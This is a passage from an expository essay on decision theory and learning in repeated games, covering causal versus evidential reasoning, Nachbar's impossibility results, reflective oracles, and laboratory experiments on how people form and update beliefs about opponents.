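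Causal decision theorists judge an option by what it brings about. They can accept that s is 2/3 and still defect, because their choice doesn't affect the opponent's move and defecting earns them 2 or 4 more, depending on that move. Evidential decision theorists judge an option by the payoff they should expect on learning that they have chosen it, so they cooperate.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends the evidential side by turning the charge of inconsistency against causal theorists. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, he points out that a causal theorist, when choosing, ignores what his choice indicates about things it does not affect, but uses that information in later decisions, and these two attitudes can clash. Weirich's (2015) review of his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* describes one of Ahmed's cases, Newcomb Insurance.

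A reliable predictor has put $100 in a closed box if she foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that he would take a second box as well. The second box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the player must bet on whether she was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. His totals are as follows:

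| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet "right"** | 125 | −75 |
| **One box, bet "wrong"** | 75 | 75 |
| **Two boxes, bet "right"** | 25 | 25 |
| **Two boxes, bet "wrong"** | 175 | −25 |

When the time comes to bet, anyone who thinks the predictor is right more than three times in four will bet on "right". Yet by causal standards, both plans that include this bet are worse than an available alternative. Taking two boxes and betting on "right" yields a sure $25, while taking one box and betting on "wrong" yields a sure $75. Taking one box and betting on "right" yields $50 less than taking two boxes and betting on "wrong", whatever the predictor foresaw. A causal theorist who compares whole plans will therefore want to bet on "wrong", but if he thinks the predictor is right more than three times in four, he will bet on "right" when the time comes. An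 evidential theorist who is sure of the predictor plans to take one box and bet on "right", expects $125, and carries out the plan.

Wolfgang Schwarz answers this argument in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He argues that a person controls only his present choice and should think of his later choices as he would of someone else's. Two people who defect against each other would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone, so on the causal view neither made a mistake. Similarly, the player at the betting stage can no longer change which boxes he took, so a plan that would have required taking different ones is irrelevant. Weirich similarly distinguishes direct control over a choice from indirect control over a sequence of choices.

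Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* shows that committing to a plan can even leave a player worse off. Suppose the player may also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor cannot foresee how it will land. If he had to choose a whole plan at once, the only one he would still endorse after choosing it would be to toss the coin and bet on "wrong", which averages $75. When choosing one step at a time, under the version of causal theory Schwarz prefers, he takes one box, bets on "right" and gets $125.

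I think this answer successfully defends each separate choice. But a causal theorist who accepts it can no longer assume that he will carry out the plan he likes best, and game theorists make that assumption whenever they treat a repeated game as a single choice of strategy.

The answer is also harder to accept when the player pays to protect himself from his own later choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives such a case, which Schwarz also discusses in *More troublesome sequential choices*. A player may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither, and a reliable predictor has put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. At least one box must contain $3, so he must think one of them at least 50% likely to contain it, and therefore worth at least $1.50. The causal theorist buys that box and probably finds it empty, because the predictor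 probably foresaw his choice. If he can pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid the offer, he will, although he could keep the 20 cents by buying nothing.

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a sequence of choices in which evidential theorists predictably earn less than causal theorists. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that every theory satisfying two attractive postulates has a similar problem, under the assumptions about belief that make both evidential and causal decision theory look dynamically inconsistent.

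The player who learns about resemblance can still prefer not to know his opponent's move. Suppose s is 1/2 and someone offers to tell him the move before he chooses. He knows that he would then defect whatever he heard, as most of Shafir and Tversky's subjects did. He also infers that an opponent who decides as he does would defect, so he expects 5.5 if he hears the move and 6 if he chooses without hearing it. He would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid hearing it. Nobody can make him this offer when both players move at the same time in every round, but when they take turns, the second player always learns the first player's move before choosing.

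## Can a prior be open-minded and still contain the truth?

A Bayesian player learns to predict his opponent if his prior gives some weight to the opponent's actual strategy. Bayes' rule determines how he revises a prior, but it doesn't guarantee that a suitable one exists. The difficulty is that the opponent may also be learning and choosing best replies, so his strategy can be as elaborate as the player's own.

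Even a prior that covers every possible strategy won't let a player learn to predict them all. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that for any forecasting rule, there is an opponent who defeats it. This opponent cooperates whenever the rule gives cooperation a probability of one half or less, and otherwise defects, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round. The player therefore has to decide which strategies to take seriously.

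### Three strategies for matching pennies

In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Nachbar supposes that each player takes three strategies seriously: tossing a fair coin every round, always playing heads, and always playing tails. Each player would learn to predict an opponent who used any of the three. For example, if each strategy has a prior probability of 1/3 and the opponent always plays heads, the probability the player gives to that strategy rises to 2/3 after one round, 4/5 after two and 8/9 after three.

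His best reply is to make either move in the first round and then play whatever beats the move he saw. This is not one of the three strategies, because it depends on what the opponent did. So each player is sure that his opponent uses a strategy that an opponent with the same beliefs would not choose.

Suppose player 1 starts with heads and player 2 with tails. Player 1 now expects tails and switches to tails. Player 2 expects heads and stays with tails, so player 1 wins the second round. Player 2 has now seen one heads and one tails, which rules out everything except a fair coin. Every move is equally good against a fair coin, so staying with tails forever is a best reply. Player 1 keeps seeing tails and playing tails, so player 2 loses every round from the second onwards, still certain that he faces a fair coin. After any other pair of opening moves, one of the two can also go on losing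 forever.

If both players tossed coins, they would be in equilibrium, and each would have given the truth a probability of 1/3. But tossing a coin is not a best reply for a player who gives any weight to the other two strategies, since he can do better once he has seen a move. It would be a best reply only if he were certain from the start that his opponent was tossing a coin.

Adding the missing best replies to the list doesn't help, because the best reply to a longer list is even more complex. If the players consider every strategy that depends on at most the last ten rounds, the best reply depends on earlier rounds too. If they consider every strategy that a computer program can carry out, no program can carry out the best reply.

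### The evil twin

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves a general theorem that also covers players who randomise and who only come close to maximising. (The two papers appeared in journals in 2005 and 1997 respectively.) Each player has a class of strategies, which the other player takes seriously. Nachbar considers three conditions:

- **Learnability.** Whichever strategies from the two classes the players use, each player's forecasts of the next move become accurate, except in a negligible share of rounds.
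- **Consistency.** For every ε above 0, each player's class contains a strategy that is within ε of a best reply to his beliefs after every history he thinks possible.
- **Diversity.** If one player's class contains a strategy that doesn't randomise, the other's class contains one that answers it move for move under any fixed rule, such as "tails whenever he plays heads". If a class contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains one that doesn't, and that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.

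Nachbar calls the third condition CS, for caution and symmetry. Any class defined by a limit on complexity, such as a maximum length of memory, satisfies it.

The theorem is that in many games no beliefs meet all three conditions. It holds at every discount factor if the most a player can guarantee himself with one fixed move is less than the lowest payoff an opponent could hold him to when he knows the odds with which the opponent picks each move. In matching pennies the two payoffs are −1 and 0. If the game fails this test but neither player has a dominant move, the theorem still holds for impatient players.

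The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. In matching pennies, if player 1's strategy doesn't randomise, its evil twin is a strategy for player 2 that makes the opposite move in every round. By diversity, the evil twin is in player 2's class, so by learnability player 1 would come to forecast its moves almost perfectly. He would then expect to lose nearly every round for a long time, although tossing a coin would bring him 0 on average. So his strategy is not a best reply after that history, but consistency requires it to be one after every history he thinks possible. This rules out every strategy in his class that doesn't randomise. A randomising strategy is a best reply only if every move it might make is one, so the second half of the diversity condition rules out randomising strategies too.

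Player 2 need not actually use the evil twin. It is enough that player 1 could have learned to predict it.

A variant of the argument undermines the appealing principle that a player should think it possible that his opponent reasons as he does. Suppose two players each choose X or Y. Both get 0 if they both choose X and 1 if they both choose Y. If they choose differently, the one who chose X gets 10 and the other gets 9. When both use the same strategy, they make the same move in every round, so neither ever gets more than 1 in a round. Yet whatever probabilities a player assigns to his opponent's next move, one of his own moves has an expected payoff of at least 5. So no strategy is a best reply to beliefs that would let the player learn to predict an opponent using that same strategy. Nachbar concludes that some naivety about opponents is unavoidable.

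The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant and any reasonable class of strategies includes always defecting. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a class that contains the best reply to every belief about which of its strategies the opponent is using. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Once either player has defected, no strategy in the class cooperates again, so a player only has to decide when to stop cooperating, and every such decision is a strategy in the class.

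The class loses this property if tit for tat is added. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, suppose a player assigns a probability of about 2/3 to an opponent who always defects and 1/3 to one who plays tit for tat. Always defecting is worth 42 and tit for tat about 50.7. Defecting in the first round and cooperating from then on only if the opponent cooperated in that round is worth 51.6. This better strategy is neither tit for tat nor one of the original strategies.

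Nachbar claims only that open-mindedness cannot ensure that players reach equilibrium, not that open-minded players must fail to reach it. He also identifies a weak point in the theorem, which is that his diversity condition ignores payoffs. A prudent player might think some strategies less likely because they would hurt the opponent who used them.

### Payoffs that the other player does not know

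Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar conclusion without any condition on what players take seriously. In their example, the loser at matching pennies buys the winner an ice cream if both play heads, a milk shake if both play tails, and a cola or a bag of chips if the coins differ. Each player knows how much he likes each treat, but not how much the other player likes it.

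Suppose both players could predict each other. If player 1 were sure to play heads, player 2 would foresee it and play tails, and player 1 would foresee that and switch to tails. So at least one of them must randomise, which a payoff-maximiser does only when exactly indifferent between heads and tails.

Say that player 1 gains 1.02 from matching on heads and 1 from matching on tails, and loses 1 otherwise. If he expects heads with probability q, heads is worth 2.02q − 1 and tails 1 − 2q, so he is indifferent only if q is exactly 2/4.02, or about 0.4975. But his forecast depends only on his prior and the record so far, and there are four possible records after one round, 16 after two, and so on. All the forecasts he might ever make therefore fit in a single infinite list. Nature drew his payoffs from a continuous range, so the probability that the list contains the forecast that makes him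 indifferent is zero.

James Jordan had already used this argument for players who care only about the current round, and Foster and Young extend it to any discount factors below 1. A patient player may be indifferent because of what each move would lead to later, so the condition for indifference is no longer a simple equation. But in a nearly zero-sum game, two players who predict each other well cannot both expect to gain much, and each can secure about 0 by tossing a coin. If one of them strongly favoured one move, the other would foresee it and profit. Both would therefore have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which Foster and Young show also has probability zero.

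Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the moves, after a small random amount has been permanently added to each payoff. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem holds for any priors and any learning rules, including non-Bayesian ones. If the random amounts are normally distributed, they can be of any size, so every game has some chance of becoming one of this kind.

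Players can fail to predict each other even when an observer who only counted moves would see nothing wrong. In matching pennies, for example, the frequencies of fictitious play approach the equilibrium. The theorem also depends on exact maximisation, because a player who sometimes makes the slightly worse move can randomise without being exactly indifferent.

### Predicting only sensible opponents

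*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) keeps Nachbar's diversity condition but weakens learnability. Players need to predict only the play that results when both choose near-best replies, not the play from every combination of strategies in the two classes. Norman proves that this weaker learnability condition, together with consistency, is enough for play over any fixed number of future rounds to approach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

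In one of his examples, both players get 2 if player 1 chooses heads and player 2 chooses tails, 1 if they choose the reverse, and 0 if they choose the same side. Nachbar's theorem applies, because an evil twin who copies player 1's every move holds him to 0. But the twin also gets 0, and an opponent who predicted player 1 well would not keep copying him. Player 1 loses nothing by being unable to predict such an opponent.

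Under Norman's condition, the only opponent who can cause trouble is one who gains by hurting the player, whom Norman calls an evil genius. Matching pennies has such an opponent, since player 2's best reply to any fixed move makes player 1 lose 1. In the other game, player 2's best reply to heads gives player 1 his highest payoff. Norman proves that a version of Nachbar's conflict remains in games like matching pennies when players are impatient.

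He also gives a positive result for games in which players do well only by choosing the same move. Suppose each player knows that the other's strategy depends on at most the last κ rounds, and has a uniform prior over all such strategies. If κ is large enough, these strategies include near-best replies that eventually randomise until the two moves match, then repeat the match forever. With two moves and even odds, the probability that the players still haven't matched after ten rounds of randomising is 1/1024. Nachbar's condition requires players to be able to predict endless mismatches, but endless mismatches have probability zero here.

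The players must know the memory limit κ, because an opponent whose memory could be of any length might always do something new. The result shows only that suitable near-best replies exist, and players with these beliefs might choose others. The two people in the corridor collided every day even though each believed the other was playing fixed odds and gave an exact best reply to that belief.

Other priors work because someone designed them to. Norman cites Sandroni's players, who believe in advance that the opponent will reciprocate, and therefore always cooperate. He also cites Yuichi Noguchi's proof that players who only nearly maximise can approach approximate equilibrium even when their payoffs include a random part. Noguchi built their priors so that updating them amounts to testing one hypothesis after another. A player would not arrive at either kind of prior merely by being cautious.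 Players can require even less of their beliefs by using infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which describe only part of what the opponent does.

### Programs that predict each other

To cover matching pennies, a class must contain best replies even when no fixed move is safe. Suppose the players are computer programs that know each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, both run forever. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device that avoids this loop.

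A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. The program may call the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule deals with programs that contradict the oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rule allows any answer.

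In matching pennies, player 1 asks an oracle whether player 2 will play heads with a probability above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes. Player 2 asks the same about player 1 and plays tails if the answer is yes. Suppose the oracle always answered yes to player 1. He would play heads, player 2 would play tails, and the answer would be false. The oracle's answers are consistent only if they are random with even odds, so each player plays heads half the time, as in equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it.

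Leike and colleagues apply the idea to games with many rounds. Their class consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including those that ordinary programs can carry out. Since all programs can be listed in order, a prior can give each of them some weight.

The best reply to such a prior is also in the class. To find it, a player must compare the expected payoffs of his moves. A program with the oracle can estimate these as closely as it likes, but no estimate can establish an exact tie. So the player writes a program that outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2 if the first move is better and below 1/2 if the second is. He then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and plays the first move if the answer is yes and the second if it is no. In a tie the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both moves are equally good.

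*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* explains why this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. The class violates the second half of Nachbar's diversity condition. It contains a randomising strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the t-th program on the list would do. Every non-randomising strategy in the class is on the list, so in some round it makes a move that the randomising strategy plays with probability zero. Nachbar's step from non-randomising to randomising strategies therefore fails.

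Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs must be computable, and a payoff drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being computable. The oracle also assigns the odds for programs that never finish running, so it can set a player's forecast at the exact point where he is indifferent.

If the players know the repeated game they are in, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, and play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

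### When players do not know the game

A prior that contains the truth may not be enough if the players also have to learn the rules and payoffs. Leike and colleagues give an example of matching pennies in which each player sees only his own payoffs, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by changing his habit. But each thinks any change would very likely bring him 0 forever, so neither changes.

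Leike and colleagues avoid this trap with Thompson sampling, in which each player draws a hypothesis, acts on it for a while, and then draws another. If everyone does this with the oracle's class, the probability that each player is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 for every ε above 0. This holds in any game that a program can simulate, even if the players don't know at first that other players exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* gives fuller proofs and extends the construction to games with any finite number of moves. But a player who acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis is not maximising his expected payoff under his own beliefs, so he is not fully Bayesian.

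### The price of an oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, because another program could then work out the answer about itself and do the opposite. Leike and colleagues show that a program can still compute one oracle in the limit. The program gives provisional answers to a growing list of questions and revises earlier answers that turn out to be inconsistent with later ones. Each answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has.

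A player with a true oracle might also learn slowly. A natural prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the opponent's strategy is deterministic and takes 1,000 bits to describe, the earlier count of surprises allows up to 999 rounds in which the player thought the actual move less likely than not.

The assumption that all the players consult the same oracle is harder to justify. In a one-shot version of the corridor game, one oracle sends the first person left and the second right, another does the reverse, and a third has both choose at random. Two people with different oracles could collide even though each reasoned correctly from the answers he got. The shared oracle thus provides some of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain. Nachbar had warned that players who both predict and maximise must already be partly in equilibrium before the first round.

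*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* concedes that the assumption is hard to defend, but suggests it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. A common culture could plausibly give people shared expectations, but they presumably acquired that culture through past dealings with one another, which a theory of learning would also have to explain.

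## How people update in experiments

Experimenters can't observe a player's prior, but they can pay players to forecast their opponent's next move, and then compare the forecasts with each theory's predictions. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, did this with 28 students, who each played the following game 60 times against the same opponent.

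| | Player 2 chooses green | Player 2 chooses red |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Player 1 chooses red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

The two players' payoffs always add up to 8, so neither can gain by cooperating. In the only equilibrium, each chooses green 40 per cent of the time. If player 1 thinks player 2 is more likely than that to choose green, he should choose green. If player 2 thinks the same about player 1, he should choose red.

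Before each round, the students wrote down how likely they thought each move was. A student who gave probability r to the move his opponent then made earned 10 × (1 − (1 − r)²) cents. This formula rewards honesty. For example, someone who thinks red has a 70 per cent chance expects to earn 7.9 cents if he says so, and 7 cents if he claims to be certain of red.

### Stated beliefs and past frequencies

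A fictitious player's forecast soon settles, because one more observation hardly changes a long record. The students' forecasts moved by 28 percentage points on average from one round to the next. They differed from the frequencies of past play by about 25 points on average, and the gap was nearly as large in the last 20 rounds as in the first 20.

The students nevertheless seem to have acted on these forecasts. About 75 per cent of their moves were best replies to the forecast they had just written down. About 55 per cent were best replies to a forecast based on how often the opponent had made each move in the past, and about 55 per cent were best replies to a forecast that the opponent would repeat his last move. Moves chosen by tossing a coin would be best replies 50 per cent of the time.

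The students' forecasts were poor. The average student earned $4.26 for them, but would have earned $4.43 by reporting the past frequencies and $4.50 by writing down 50 per cent in every round. The payment formula penalises bold forecasts heavily, which explains part of the shortfall. However, a player who gave a best reply to the stated forecasts would have earned 4.19 points a round, slightly more than the 4.15 from best replies to the frequencies.

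Nyarko and Schotter mention another possible explanation for the close match between forecasts and moves. A student may choose his move for some other reason and then state a forecast that justifies it. The 75 per cent figure would then not be evidence that beliefs guide choices.

Asking for forecasts may also change how people play. Nyarko and Schotter found only a small difference, with best replies to past frequencies at 55 per cent when they asked and 59 per cent when they did not. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008), however, found an effect in a repeated version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. Asking altered the path of play and made models of belief learning fit better, though only for the player whose own possible payoffs were very unequal.

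Counting how often each move has been played makes more sense against a whole population than against one person who may be adapting. In a third version of the game, Nyarko and Schotter therefore paired the students at random in each round. Best replies to the stated forecasts still made up a larger share of moves (79 per cent) than best replies to the frequencies (67 per cent).

### Learning from payoffs, from beliefs, or from both

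People can also learn without forming any belief about the opponent. In reinforcement learning, a player tends to repeat moves that have earned high payoffs. Suppose player 1 chooses green and player 2 chooses red. Player 1 gets 3 but would have got 5 by choosing red. A reinforcement learner counts only the 3 he received, so he becomes more likely to choose green. A fictitious player leans towards red, because he has seen his opponent choose red and red earns more against it.

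In 1999 Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined the two kinds of learning in a model called experience-weighted attraction. Each move has a score, and moves with higher scores are more likely. After every round, the score becomes

(φ × N × old score + w × payoff) ÷ (ρN + 1).

The payoff is what the move earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's actual move. The weight w is 1 for the move the player made and d for the others. N measures accumulated experience and becomes ρN + 1 after the round. φ and ρ determine how fast old experience fades.

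If d is 0, the player credits only the move he made, which is reinforcement learning. If d is 1 and ρ equals φ, each move's score is the average payoff it would have earned against the opponent's past moves, with older ones counting less. That average is the payoff he would expect from the move if he used the same weighted record to forecast what the opponent will do next, so he behaves like a fictitious player with a fading memory and some noise. If d is 1/2, the player credits green with 3 and red with 2.5 in the round just described.

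Nyarko and Schotter fitted this model and several others to each student's moves. They scored each model by the squared difference between the probability it assigned to a move and what the student did, counted as 1 if the student made that move and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a model that always assigned 50 per cent would score 0.25.

| Model | Same opponent throughout | New opponent each round |
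|---|---|---|
| **Stated forecasts** | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| **Experience-weighted attraction** | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| **Past frequencies with fading memory** | 0.206 | 0.182 |
| **Fictitious play** | 0.228 | 0.198 |
| **Reinforcement** | 0.247 | 0.235 |

Camerer and Ho's model fits better than the simpler rules it contains. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the model has seven parameters fitted to each student and is scored on the same moves used to fit them. Reinforcement alone predicts moves in this game hardly better than a coin toss.

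*Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, by Nyarko and Schotter, finds that a model based on students' stated forecasts beat Camerer and Ho's model for 22 of the 28 students who kept the same opponent, and for 17 of the 28 who did not. The forecast-based model also predicts changes from one round to the next far better than its rivals. The comparison is uneven, because that model gets a new report from the student in every round, while its rivals get only past moves and payoffs. The result shows that the forecasts contain information about a student's next move that past moves and payoffs do not, but it doesn't show how students form them.

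### Forecasts in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, unlike in a game of pure conflict, players can sustain cooperation, and each also has to predict how the opponent will respond to him. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2022), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked 302 people for forecasts in this game. Each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 63 and the cooperator 22. Some subjects played games of exactly eight rounds. Others played games that continued after each round with probability 7/8, and so also lasted eight rounds on average. Subjects changed partners after every game, and the questions about beliefs began only after the fourth, so that they would not affect how people first approached the game.

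When a game continues with probability 7/8 after each round, a player whose opponent uses either grim trigger or constant defection should cooperate in the first round if he thinks the probability of grim trigger is above about 0.19. A little over 80 per cent of experienced subjects cooperated in the first round. The figure was about the same in games with a known end, where standard theory predicts no cooperation.

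On average over eight rounds, forecasts came within one percentage point of the true cooperation rate in the games with a known end, and within two points in the others. Forecasts also responded strongly to play. Subjects who cooperated in the first round and whose partner defected lowered their forecasts by more than 40 points on average.

Subjects also took the length of the game into account in their forecasts. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance of cooperation in the eighth above 95 per cent if the game might continue, and below 60 per cent if that round was the last. A player who expected his opponent to repeat his last move would make the same forecast in both cases. Subjects also did not simply report what they had seen in earlier games. In 58 per cent of cases, their first-round forecast was more than 20 percentage points away from the cooperation rate they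 had met so far.

Two errors persisted. Subjects underestimated first-round cooperation by 11 points in games without a known end, and overestimated seventh-round cooperation by 9.5 points in games with one. Individual forecasts could also be much less accurate than the averages. In games without a known end, subjects who had cooperated while the other player defected placed the chance of cooperation in the correct third of the scale only 29 per cent of the time.

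Aoyagi and colleagues then used the forecasts to work out what subjects believed about the opponent's strategy. Suppose a subject considers only constant defection, unconditional cooperation and grim trigger, and puts the chance of cooperation in the first round at 0.6. He must then give constant defection a probability of 0.4. If he defects, sees the opponent cooperate, and lowers his forecast of cooperation to 0.1, he must think grim trigger nine times as likely as unconditional cooperation. He therefore began with a probability of 0.54 for grim trigger and 0.06 for unconditional cooperation. The actual analysis used ten strategies, allowed for errors, and pooled the forecasts of people who seemed to play the same strategy.

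In games without a known end, the results were as follows for four of these groups:

| Subject's own strategy | Probability he gave to others using it | Estimated share who used it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 25% | 36% |
| **Grim trigger** | 80% | 18% |
| **Always cooperate** | 80% | 11% |
| **Always defect** | 100% | 9% |

Except for the tit-for-tat players, subjects greatly overestimated how many others played as they did. This looks like the social projection behind evidential equilibrium, but their beliefs may also have influenced which strategy they chose. Someone who expects everybody to defect has a good reason to defect, whatever led him to expect it. Given their beliefs, most groups chose the best of the ten strategies or one close to it.

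If the unconditional cooperators really believed that 80 per cent of others cooperated whatever happened, always defecting was their best strategy and always cooperating was their worst. Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that these players cared about their partners' payoffs. A player who expected his partner to match his own choice would also always cooperate.

The disagreements lasted because subjects rarely saw evidence against their beliefs. Tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all cooperate in every round when played against each other, so subjects using them could keep different beliefs, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. The constant defectors are harder to explain, since most of their opponents must have cooperated in the first round. They made up only a tenth of the subjects, so the estimate for them is rough.

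In the eight-round games, the most common strategies cooperated until the seventh or eighth round and then defected. Given how others played, the best reply was to defect from the sixth round. About 80 per cent of subjects had beliefs that led them to cooperate for too long. With experience they came to expect earlier defection, and the average probability they gave to others defecting only in the last round fell from 49 to 29 per cent. Cooperation therefore unravelled, but slowly, because each group of cooperators expected the others to keep cooperating at least as long as they did.

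People don't always play a best reply, even when they know their opponent's strategy. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy and others in which people often failed to play a best reply to robots they knew were using grim trigger.

### Reaching an equilibrium, or teaching the opponent

Stephen Rassenti and colleagues had people act as rival firms and choose their outputs for 75 rounds. Total output came close to equilibrium, but individual firms' outputs did not.

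The earlier oligopoly example suggests one reason why learning might stall here. When M is 120, each of the two firms produces 40 in equilibrium. If one produces 30 and the other 50, the total is still 80 and the price is unchanged. The smaller firm earns 1,200 and could earn 1,225 by producing 35, while the larger earns 2,000 and could earn 2,025 by producing 45. Each firm is 10 units away from its equilibrium output but could gain only 25 by changing what it produces. An economist who looked only at the price would wrongly conclude that both had learned the equilibrium.

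In an oligopoly experiment by Peter Duersch and colleagues, cited in *Evidential Equilibria*, people played 40 rounds against computer programs that followed learning rules. The equilibrium output was 36 for each side. People averaged 47.95 and the programs 34.39.

If demand has the same form as in the earlier example, an equilibrium of 36 means that M is 108. The best reply to 34.39 is then about 37, so people produced roughly 11 more than was best for the current round. The extra output makes sense as an investment, because a program that learns from past output responds to high output by cutting its own. A person who could keep the program playing its best reply would do best to produce 54. The program would then produce 27, and the person would earn 1,458 a round instead of 1,296 in equilibrium. The firm that builds a reputation for high effort profits from a learning customer in the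 same way.

The averages fit this account only in part. The programs cut their output by less than two units, although their best reply to an output of 47.95 would have been about 30. At the average outputs, a person earns about 1,230, which is less than in equilibrium, and the program earns about 880. Someone who mainly wanted to beat the program would also produce too much. A program that never changed its output would help separate the two motives, because teaching it would be pointless.

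### Keeping a plan or ignoring dead branches

Ellsberg's urn directly tests dynamic consistency, because a person who avoids unknown odds and ignores a colour that new information has ruled out will reverse one of his choices between bets. In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) put 10 yellow balls and 20 blue or green ones in a bucket. They asked 90 people to choose between betting on yellow and betting on blue, and between betting on "yellow or green" and betting on "blue or green". They then asked both questions again, asking people to suppose that the ball drawn was not green. Each correct bet paid 4 euros.

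Dominiak and colleagues excluded six people who were indifferent in at least one choice. Of the remaining 84, 46 showed the usual aversion to unknown odds. Among these 46, 35 satisfied consequentialism but changed their choices, 6 kept their choices but violated consequentialism, and 5 changed their choices and violated consequentialism. People choosing at random would be dynamically consistent 25 per cent of the time. Only 12 per cent of all those who were not ambiguity-neutral were dynamically consistent, so the reversals were systematic.

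The answers also suggest how people update a set of priors. Of the 35 people who reversed, about 83 per cent bet on yellow once green was excluded, which fits updating every prior and judging each bet by its worst case. The rest bet on blue, which fits keeping only the priors that made the news most likely.

The design limits the result because subjects only imagined the news and each question had its own draw, so no subject gave up a bet they already held.

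In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave 157 subjects real information about a card drawn from a bag. The bag held 200 numbered cards, 66 red and 134 blue or yellow in unknown proportions, with the same mix of colours among odd and even cards. Each subject chose a colour to bet on if the card was odd and a colour if it was even. Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones wins with exactly 67 cards, whatever the mix. But a subject who makes this bet and then learns that the card is odd has a bet on blue at unknown odds, while red has a known 33 per cent chance.

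Of the 51 subjects who were averse to ambiguity, 22 began with this hedge or its mirror image. After learning whether the card was odd or even, 17 of them switched to red and 4 kept to their plan.

Another 18 of the 51 chose red for both odd and even cards and then stayed with red, which satisfies both principles. This gave them one fewer winning card in 200, a loss worth about 5 cents. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard choosing red throughout as a mental shortcut. Epstein and Schneider's player, with his enlarged set of priors, would also do this if he expected to learn whether the card was odd. But the subjects did not know that they would learn this and choose again, so they had no reason to plan for it.

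The share of ambiguity-averse subjects who were dynamically consistent was 53 per cent if those 18 are counted as consistent and 18 per cent if they are not. About three quarters satisfied consequentialism. Of the ambiguity-neutral subjects, about two thirds satisfied both principles in each experiment, as a Bayesian would.

People therefore seem more willing to abandon a plan than to let a branch they can no longer reach influence them, as did the players in Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma. The experiments do not show whether people foresee that they will abandon the plan. The subjects in Rotterdam did not expect a second choice, so we can't tell from their choices whether they never think ahead or are consistent planners who would have paid to avoid the news.

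### What stated beliefs can refute

None of the forecasting experiments shows that people break Bayes' rule. Aoyagi and colleagues assumed the rule to recover beliefs about strategies, so their results cannot test it. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, explains why the rule is difficult to test even with ideal data. He imagines an analyst who measures the beliefs of a very large group without error, before and after they receive some information. Everyone in the group starts with the same prior and updates in the same way, but the analyst does not know what they expected to hear.

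Suppose they all start by giving an opponent a 50 per cent chance of being friendly, and after watching him play, half of them say 90 per cent and the other half 70 per cent. Everybody has become more confident, which looks like a plain error. But they may have expected three kinds of evidence. Two of these, each with probability 1/4, would take them to 90 and 70 per cent, and the third, with probability 1/2, would take them to 20 per cent. The average is

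¼ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5,

so their updating obeys Bayes' rule. They were wrong only about how often the third kind would turn up.

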